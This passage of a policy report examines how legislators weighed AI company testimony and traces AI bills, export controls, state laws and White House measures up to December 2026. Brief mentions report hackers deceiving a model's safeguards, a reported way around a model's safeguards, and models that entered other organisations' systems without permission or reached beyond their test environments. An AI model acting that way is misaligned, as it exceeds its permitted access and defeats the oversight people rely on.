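Anthropic was a victim in the limited sense that the hackers deceived it and broke its terms of use. Graham had to explain to Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, that they had not broken into its systems. The main victims were the organisations the hackers attacked, none of which testified. Anthropic had also supplied the tool the hackers used, and it was selling AI for cyber defence, including a product that checks software for weaknesses.

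Each role gave Anthropic a reason to present the attack in a particular way. As a victim, it could explain the failure of its safeguards by stressing the attackers' sophistication. As the supplier, it benefited from saying that every AI developer faced the same threat. As a seller of defences, it gained if Congress concluded that only AI defences could keep up with AI attacks. These claims may all be true, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident. But in its letter of invitation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) had recognised the company's "central role" in disrupting the campaign, and it called no independent investigator.

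Graham (2025) listed Anthropic's unpaid testing agreements with the US and UK governments on his disclosure form. The form did not have to include the company's possible earnings from selling AI to defenders.

Graham recommended that Congress give CAISI a permanent legal basis, create better channels for sharing threat information, and help defenders get access to AI. When Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security worked well with Anthropic, Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components.

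The other witnesses had products or investments to promote too. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said government-backed hackers were deploying malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour during an attack. In his written statement, he said more cautiously that they were "experimenting" with it. He recommended modernising old systems and promoted Google's tools for finding and repairing flaws. Eddy Zervigon, whose company Quantum XChange sells encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, asked for earlier deadlines and more federal money for such encryption. Coates's recommendations included autonomous defence systems.

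Magaziner asked whether the country needed a baseline of safeguards for commercial AI. Hansen answered by describing Google's own security framework, and no witness proposed a legal requirement.

### Chip exports after the testimony

Graham's best argument for export controls was that the hackers behind the attack had to use an American model, so an American company could see and stop them. If China had enough advanced chips to train equally good models, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." This advantage is probably temporary, since hackers can turn to open-weight models. As Mahnken had said in June, controls would not be enough on their own.

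The administration was already loosening its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had blocked sales of the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with earlier limits, but in July it agreed to allow them again. In August NVIDIA agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. Clark wrote to the select committee in September that Anthropic was "very concerned". He argued that the H20's fast memory made it especially good for running finished models, and he cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Chinese chips.

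On 2 December Tarun Chhabra, another Anthropic executive, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Six days later President Trump said NVIDIA could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. At the December House hearing, which NVIDIA did not attend, Magaziner asked whether anyone wanted to defend the decision, and nobody did.

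NVIDIA argued, much as William Dally had to the Senate in 2023, that controls would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. The report about DeepSeek suggests that controls were working in the short term, but it does not answer this longer-term argument. Beijing weakened NVIDIA's case by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, which suggests that China wanted to replace American chips even when it could get them.

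Anthropic could also benefit commercially if fewer chips went abroad, because it competed with Chinese developers and needed huge numbers of chips itself.

| Decision | In line with Anthropic's position? | In line with NVIDIA's position? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: H20 sales to China blocked | Yes | No |
| May 2025: AI Diffusion Rule repealed | No | Yes |
| July–August 2025: H20 sales allowed again | No | Yes, apart from the payment |
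| December 2025: H200 sales approved in principle | No | Yes, apart from the payment |
| January 2026: rule sets terms for H200 licences | No | Mostly, but with limits on volume and outside testing |
| January 2026: newer Blackwell chips still restricted | Yes | No |

Congress was more sympathetic to Anthropic's view but did not stop the sales. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. NVIDIA opposed the act, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to Chinese customers who rent restricted chips through the cloud. Beall had recommended that act in June 2025. Also in January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to let Congress block chip sales much as it can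 block arms sales. Both bills still needed Senate approval.

Anthropic kept asking for limits on chip exports. In a written answer printed with the December record, Graham called keeping advanced chips from authoritarian countries "the single most important structural safeguard we have". He later helped lead a closed briefing for members of Congress about Mythos. One attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving the American lead in computing power. But the administration could license chip sales without a vote in Congress, so NVIDIA mainly had to persuade the White House.

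## How legislators treated company witnesses as experts

House members accepted almost all of Anthropic's account of the 2025 hacking campaign, although nobody outside the company could check its main figures. Australian senators had been much less willing to accept what Google and Meta told them about training data in 2024. How much legislators should trust a company witness depends on the question, because knowing how a technology works hardly helps with some decisions about it.

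A witness has technical authority if there is good reason to believe what they say about how a system works or what it has done, and policy authority if there is good reason to accept their judgement about what the law should require. Amodei had technical authority on how Claude performed in Anthropic's biology tests, but he had no special standing on how much risk the public should accept, which is a value judgement for elected legislators.

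Some questions require both technical knowledge and a value judgment. To set a computing threshold for licences, for example, legislators have to know what models of a certain size can do and decide how much danger justifies the burden on developers. Forecasts are also hard to classify, because a company may base one on private evidence and still be guessing.

The companies also had more technical knowledge than the witnesses they sent. Brad Smith had been Microsoft's general counsel, and Jack Clark had been a technology journalist. Meta's Rob Sherman worked on privacy policy and could not tell the Lords what was in his company's training data. Logan Graham, whom Anthropic sent to Congress in place of its chief executive, was less famous but knew more about the tests.

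### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They include the three at which Altman, Amodei and Smith testified, and later ones on journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony in total.

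Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes. Two theorists guided this work. Steven Lukes argued that powerful people can shape what others believe to be in their own interests, and Langdon Winner argued that early assumptions about a technology can settle how society governs it. Leach concluded that industry witnesses often expressed three ideas, which senators then took up:

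- AI will bring vast benefits, for example in medicine and on climate change.
- Its development is inevitable, so trying to stop or slow it is pointless.
- American AI companies serve the nation by promoting its values and keeping it ahead of China.

Leach worked alone, so no second coder checked the themes. The paper quotes representative passages but does not count how often each idea came up or was disputed. It is openly critical of the industry, and Leach set out to look for ideas that the industry had shaped. Leach also assumes that AI models only copy existing work and never learn. That assumption has become much harder to defend as models have improved, but most of the argument about the hearings does not depend on it.

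The description of the witnesses is less reliable. Leach writes that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and, in one passage, that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. The paper's own appendix lists all 21, with these labels:

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or ethics research | 3 |
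| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

On the broadest count, 13 of the 21 witnesses (62%) had an industry connection. But they include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who wanted stricter rules than the companies did, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. On the narrowest count, eight were industry witnesses (38%), three of whom ran small companies that worked on synthetic media. The other five came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft. They were a slight majority of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings, where the subcommittee discussed general rules for AI. No large AI company testified at the other three hearings.

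### Influence or prior agreement

Leach's evidence of influence is strongest on benefits. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI hoped its systems would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not do so. In July Senator Blumenthal mentioned both while describing AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. He may have picked up the examples elsewhere, since they are common in discussions of AI. Academic witnesses also encouraged this optimism. Stuart Russell, who wanted tougher laws than Amodei did, estimated the cash value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more.

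The evidence that legislators took the idea of AI's inevitability from company witnesses is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of NVIDIA saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it in May 2023 and Dally in September, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony.

Leach also argues that Blumenthal's belief that AI was inevitable made him unwilling to consider rules that would slow it or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal doubted in July that a pause would happen, but less than two months later he and Hawley proposed licences that would have covered GPT-4. He evidently thought the government could regulate AI even if it could not stop it.

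Senators had also worried about Chinese AI before these hearings. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, partly because of competition with China. But the commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to Leach, in 2020 the commission recommended public spending on AI research infrastructure. Some of what looks like prior agreement may therefore result from earlier influence.

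Private meetings make it even harder to find the source of an idea. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the friendly tone of the May 2023 hearing showed the effectiveness of events such as Altman's private dinner with lawmakers. At the hearing, Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators privately, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. His remark confirms that the companies had access, but not that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

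Transcripts alone cannot show whether executives influenced senators or the senators already agreed with them. A stronger study would track what senators said before and after meeting the companies, and compare them with colleagues who had no such meetings. Leach shows that senators and executives shared some assumptions. This matters even if the assumptions did not come from the executives, because senators are less likely to question ideas they already hold.

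### Other research on industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, including researchers and staff of advocacy groups and think tanks. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews as an important way for companies to influence policy. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, control of information in nine and the status of industry figures in seven.

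These numbers show what the interviewees worried about, not how much each channel changed policy. The interviewer may have prompted some answers by showing them a table of possible channels before asking which mattered. None of the interviewees worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI, and only two interviews were with current or former congressional staff. But two researchers coded the transcripts independently and mostly agreed, a check that Leach's study lacks.

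Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. Many were concerned about how much influence the industry had, and most feared it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which LeCun accused Altman and Amodei of attempting.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. At a hearing, the staffer said, they mixed very helpful information with points that served the company. The staffer also said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Legislators can lose a disagreement about values if they let a company make it about engineering.

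Other research suggests that companies offer policymakers little evidence that outsiders can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies on AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Businesses cited far more websites than research articles. When they cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

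Tran and colleagues see this as evidence against the theory that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. They distinguish an issue advocate, who uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, from an honest broker, who uses it to show policymakers a wider range of options. But a long list of sources doesn't make someone an honest broker, because an advocacy group can choose studies that all support its side. A company may also be unable to cite its most important evidence because that evidence is unpublished, as Anthropic's biology study was. The business comments came from many kinds of firms, few of which build frontier models.

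Almost every company witness at the hearings was an issue advocate in this sense. The role is legitimate, but a legislator who asks an issue advocate to design the law is treating them as an honest broker.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 cases of industry pressure outside hearings that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The cases came from 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The researchers were looking for capture in articles about events that attracted heavy lobbying, so the findings show how varied companies' methods were but not how often they worked.

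Committees also influence what they hear by choosing their witnesses. Ban and colleagues found that US House committees invited a higher share of witnesses from corporations, universities and think tanks when a hearing had no bill attached, and more from trade associations, labour unions and membership groups when it did. The Senate's AI hearings in 2023 fit this pattern, since the subcommittee was still looking for ideas and heard only from companies and academics.

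Congress may have reduced the supply of independent witnesses when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had used the office most with other committees. After the closure, the share of university and think-tank witnesses fell by at least 24% in those two committees relative to the others. This suggests that in-house experts had helped committees find outside ones, though two committees are a small sample and Congress cut committee staff at the same time.

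### Six ways of dealing with a company witness

Legislators granted, limited or contested the companies' authority in six main ways.

| What legislators did | Example | Effect on the witness's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for instruction | Kennedy asked Altman which rules he would make | Granted it |
| Sought endorsement of a ready-made plan | Blumenthal presented his licensing framework to Smith | Used it to support the plan |
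| Asked about money | Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic | Limited it by exposing an interest |
| Demanded a yes or no | Shoebridge asked whether Meta had used Australians' public posts | Confined it to one point |
| Set a rival expert against the witness | The Bishop of Leeds quoted Ian Hogarth to Meta and Microsoft | Contested it |
| Found a risk of capture in a report | The Lords committee warned about reliance on industry experts | Limited it after the hearing |

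The same legislator could treat company witnesses in several of these ways. In May 2023 Hawley asked the witnesses to help senators "get our heads around" what large language models could do. In July he questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, and in September he challenged Smith over children's use of Microsoft's chatbot. He may have come to trust the companies less, but his questions had also shifted from how the technology worked to who controlled it and what they were doing with it, subjects that called for more suspicion.

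Hawley sensibly wanted to understand the technology, and he brought a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google on whether language models could predict public opinion. Kennedy was careless in asking a company executive to write the rules for his own industry. But Hawley missed an opportunity when he asked Altman whether people should worry about the effect on elections without asking what OpenAI had measured. Altman said it was one of his greatest concerns and gave no data. Marcus pointed out that people outside OpenAI did not know what GPT-4's training data contained, and Hawley moved on to another subject.

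Legislators who seek endorsement use the witness's authority to support their own plans, as Blumenthal did for licensing and Cruz did for limits on state laws. Both had mostly decided what they wanted, so they learned more from the testimony about which companies would support them than about whether their plans would work. In May 2025, leading Republicans on the Commerce Committee echoed many of the executives' views, Tech Policy Press reported. Such agreement can look like expert confirmation when the chair has called a panel that already shares his opinion.

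Demanding a yes or no works well when the answer is a fact the company knows, but badly on questions of policy. Meta's answer of "Correct" to Shoebridge settled what the company had done with Australians' posts. Altman gave Graham and Cruz opposite short answers about government approval, and neither found out which models should need it.

Questions about money can reveal why a witness might be biased, but not whether the witness is wrong. Google's investment in Anthropic had no bearing on whether Amodei had described the biology tests accurately. To check that, the subcommittee needed another expert who had seen the results. A rival expert with enough access to the evidence is therefore a better check on technical claims than questions about money. Marcus could challenge Altman's motives and proposals, but he could not test OpenAI's claims about unreleased models any better than the senators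 could.

### Follow-up questions and written findings

The British format made it easier to stay on one subject. Lord Foster asked Microsoft's Owen Larter three times whether creators should get paid, and Larter's answers showed that he did not want to commit himself. At the May 2023 hearing, US senators had seven minutes each in their first round. Dick Durbin covered liability, IBM's reasons for wanting regulation, a new US agency and international rules in one turn. Altman told him that he did not know the right answer on liability and would "love to collaborate with you to figure it out". Durbin moved on to other points and never found out what OpenAI would accept.

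The extra time in London did not always help. Baroness Stowell ran short of time before Larter could answer her question about recalling models.

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's procedure had its own advantages. It put witnesses under oath, and senators could follow up with written questions. It also seated critics beside the companies, so Gary Marcus could challenge Sam Altman on the spot, whereas the House of Lords heard publishers and AI developers on separate days.

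Committees differed more in how they used the answers. The Lords committee had to weigh conflicting evidence and state in its report which arguments it accepted. The Australian committee recorded in its report which questions the companies had avoided, so not answering had some public consequences for them.

A congressional committee can publish findings, but it doesn't have to. Blumenthal and Hawley did not explain in their framework which testimony had persuaded them. The Senate record therefore contains Altman's claims, Marcus's objections and the written replies, but no judgement from the subcommittee on who was right, so reporters and lobbyists can quote whichever part they like.

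A committee that writes a report can still misjudge the evidence, as the Lords arguably did when they dismissed the possibility of extreme risks in the next decade. But people can compare the report's reasoning with the transcripts and criticise it.

### Whether deference was reasonable

Much of the deference was defensible. Only the companies could describe their unreleased models, internal tests and training data. Several of their witnesses, including Amodei, LeCun and Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind, were distinguished researchers. In May 2023 most legislators were new to the subject, and Durbin said he was not sure Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. Hostile questions might have produced rehearsed, legally cautious answers. Altman and Amodei also supported rules that could have limited their companies, which gave senators some reason to think they were not just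 serving their own interests.

The argument against treating company witnesses as experts is that senators often deferred to them on subjects where the companies had no special knowledge. Senators asked executives whether the country needed a new agency, how to divide liability, what a privacy law should contain and whether states should be able to pass their own laws. A constitutional lawyer, an economist or a former regulator could have answered at least as well and would have had less money at stake.

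West saw a political danger in the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress. She called it "a convenient narrative" because it shifts responsibility from the public's representatives to the industry that benefits. A legislator doesn't need to understand how a neural network works to decide whether a person injured by one should be able to sue its developer.

Legislators also accepted general assurances on technical matters where the companies should have had detailed evidence. In May 2025 Altman told Klobuchar that OpenAI's models were not completely accurate but that "users are smart", and according to Goldman she seemed satisfied. OpenAI could have told her how often its models made mistakes on medical or legal questions, and whether it had tested people's ability to notice them. Even if she trusted Altman completely, she would have learned more by asking for these details.

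A few practices helped separate technical questions from policy ones. The simplest was for witnesses to say where their expertise ended, as Ghahramani did on copyright. Marcus said that the diplomacy needed for an international agency was above his "pay grade", though he went on to recommend one. Committee chairs could ask every witness at the start to state the limits of their expertise.

Asking different witnesses about different parts of a problem also worked. On copyright, the Lords asked developers how models used data, publishers how they sold licences, and an independent scholar what the law allowed. This let the peers decide for themselves what was fair, without needing any one witness to be an authority on everything.

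Precise written requests, such as the Australian committee's question about 28 Google products, were the best way to use the companies' special knowledge. Google's incomplete answer was informative because the question was factual and someone at the company could have found the full answer.

Legislators could also get inside knowledge from former employees. Those who testified to the Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 had worked at leading companies and no longer had to defend an employer's position, but their knowledge was already going out of date.

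## Which proposals became law or policy

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. The proposals that company witnesses made in Washington mostly became company promises, executive orders or state laws. For each of the main proposals, the table gives the later measure that most resembles it, whether or not the testimony influenced that measure.

| Proposal | Witness and date | Nearest later measure | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
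|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman, May 2023; Smith, September 2023 | Federal release controls, June 2026 | Export controls are binding; the related framework is voluntary | Framework unpublished; a licensing bill has not passed |
| Tests before release | Altman, May 2023; Amodei, July 2023 | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, August 2024 | Voluntary | Testing continues under the institute's new name |
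| Independent audits | Altman, May 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies have until 31 December to hire auditors |
| Published information about models and risks | Altman and Montgomery, May 2023; Clark, June 2025 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Binding | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Reports of serious failures | Amodei, July 2023, agreeing with Blumenthal | The same two state laws | Binding | As above |
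| Better measurement of risks, led by NIST | Amodei, July 2023 | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | No power over developers | Operating as CAISI |
| Strict rules for high-risk uses | Montgomery, May 2023 | No general federal law | None | Not adopted |
| An international body like the IAEA | Altman, May 2023 | Network of national testing bodies, November 2024 | Voluntary | No inspectorate exists |
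| One federal framework in place of state laws | Altman and Smith, May 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Directs federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws | Congress has passed no framework |
| Tighter limits on chip exports to China | Clark, June 2025 | Rule on H200 licences, January 2026 | Binding | Looser than Clark wanted |

The binding measures on AI models mostly require companies to disclose information. The federal government did not show that it could stop a model's release until June 2026, when it used export controls, which Congress had designed for other purposes.

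### From voluntary commitments to a reporting rule

On 21 July 2023, between Altman's hearing and Amodei's, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased models from theft, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated material.

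The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covered much the same issues. But the promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the best available at the time, so OpenAI promised nothing new about GPT-4.

President Biden made some of these proposals legal requirements with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to report the training to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected the model and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

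The reporting requirement in Biden's order was close to the registration that Altman had suggested, but it did not require a licence. A developer whose tests revealed a serious danger had to report it but could still release the model. Few if any models had reached the main threshold when Biden signed the order, so the requirement mostly applied to future models.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finalized it. California and New York later used the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in their own laws.

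### A testing body without powers

Amodei asked Congress to fund better testing and suggested that NIST oversee it. In November 2023 the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public information about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

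The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Many other leading developers have since agreed to pre-release testing, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The think tank sees the programme as a reason not to legislate, because companies could share a new model with CAISI a few weeks before release without any new law.

Of the lasting federal institutions, CAISI probably comes closest to what a company requested. It is also the part of Amodei's plan that restricts developers least. He wanted to require companies to pass tests, but CAISI only tests models that companies choose to provide, and it can't stop a release if the results are bad.

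### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above the computing threshold. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million.

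New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The signed act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Under these laws, a company writes its own safety rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. This is closer to what Meta's Rob Sherman described to the House of Lords in November 2023 than to Altman's plan, in which an agency would have set the tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks of this kind. A developer can comply by following a weak framework, although publication lets outsiders see that it is weak. California legislators dropped a requirement for independent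 audits from SB 53 before passing it.

### The release controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

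Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone until 1 July, so the effect was wider than the chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5 that the Brennan Center (2026) described. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, after Amazon apparently reported a way around the model's safeguards.

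Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" for users. The administration approved a general release around 8 July.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps amount to licensing. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but says that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether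 it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to their models.

Conner's argument is convincing as a description of what happened that summer. A licence is permission that a government can withdraw, and in practice both Anthropic and OpenAI needed permission. The legal position is less clear. Just Security published an argument that the administration could not lawfully require permits without statutory authority, and that courts would soon block any attempt. A developer could test this by ignoring a request and suing if the government retaliated. But it might have to keep its product off the market during the case, so it has a strong reason to cooperate.

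Altman's 2023 plan combined the power to revoke a licence with set tests and independent audits. In 2026 the government used a similar power without published tests or outside checks on its decisions. Brad Smith's comparison with aircraft certification also fits badly, because the rules that aircraft must meet are published.

The secrecy also creates a political risk. Conner suggests that an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. The James Madison Institute, which disagrees with him on much else, warned that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but not remove it.

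Just over a year after Altman and Smith warned senators against prior approval, companies faced an informal version of it, probably with fewer protections than a statute would have given them. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation.

### Audits by agreement

Several companies disclosed in mid-2026 that their models had got into other organisations' systems without permission or reached beyond their test environments. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted compulsory, independent audits.

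Trump chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
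- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A poll that month found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

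In early December the White House announced deadlines for the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they must hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

These audits are the closest the federal government has come to the independent audits that Altman recommended in 2023. He wanted auditors to check models against an agency's standards, whereas these auditors will check whether a company's own controls work, and there may be no minimum standards for those controls in the first month. The company also chooses its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company.

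### The bills before Congress

Congress was slower. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none had reached the House floor. The same week, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

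Two earlier proposals came partly from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, included a voluntary federal testing programme and a three-year block on state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

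By December there were three main proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and two Democrats and a Republican had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table compares them with the 2023 testimony, using the account of the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Issue | Company witnesses in 2023 | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
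|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Altman wanted a new agency; IBM did not | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Same | Same |
| Permission to release | Altman and Smith wanted licences | No binding safety standards, but government could block a dangerous model | Approval required | Models must meet government standards; government could block release |
| Who tests | Altman wanted independent auditors; Amodei also wanted government experts | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
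| Speed of development | Amodei said strict tests might slow it | No direct limit | No direct limit | Government could require limits |
| State laws | IBM wanted federal law to override them | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

MONITOR is closest to what Altman and Smith recommended in 2023, while SAFE AI goes beyond anything a company witness proposed that year. SAFE AI would let officials limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions, whereas Altman had wanted businesses and users to share responsibility.

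Most of the SAFE AI bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The delay is a serious weakness because, according to the forecast Jack Clark gave the House in 2025, powerful AI would arrive before the main rules took effect.

### Where the companies stand

The six signatories of the September accord have accepted audits and board oversight in principle, and agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Microsoft, whose president had endorsed licences in 2023, did not sign. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have called for standards to keep people in control of AI as it approaches superintelligence.

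More is known about Anthropic's position because someone leaked its draft of a federal bill to *Politico* in October 2026. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and users, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from allowing the release.

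The draft would also override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 only 13 months earlier. It had always preferred federal rules, so replacing a state law was not in itself a reversal. But the draft would impose a rigid law, which conflicts with Amodei's 2023 testimony to senators that rules needed to change as people learned how AI systems fail.

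Hashim thought the draft reflected commercial interests and Anthropic's bad experience with the administration, which had forced it to withdraw two models. This is plausible, since a company that has lost its main product to an unexplained order has good reason to want a judge involved. Hashim also thought the draft had useful provisions on security and automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

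### Testimony compared with lobbying

Lobbyists can send officials changes to a particular clause, which is more specific than the principles witnesses usually discuss at hearings. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *TIME* published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman's hearing. The final AI Act put general-purpose models in a separate category with their own duties.

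This contradicted Altman's testimony less than it might seem, because the licences he proposed would also have exempted OpenAI's existing products. But when senators heard the company ask for regulation, they had not seen what it said about a law actually under consideration.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess catastrophic risks, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Altman and Amodei had recommended much of this in some form. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to let the state act mainly after harm had happened or was imminent, arguing that the field was too young for detailed rules. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request for compulsory tests before release. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits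 probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they followed certain federal or European arrangements.

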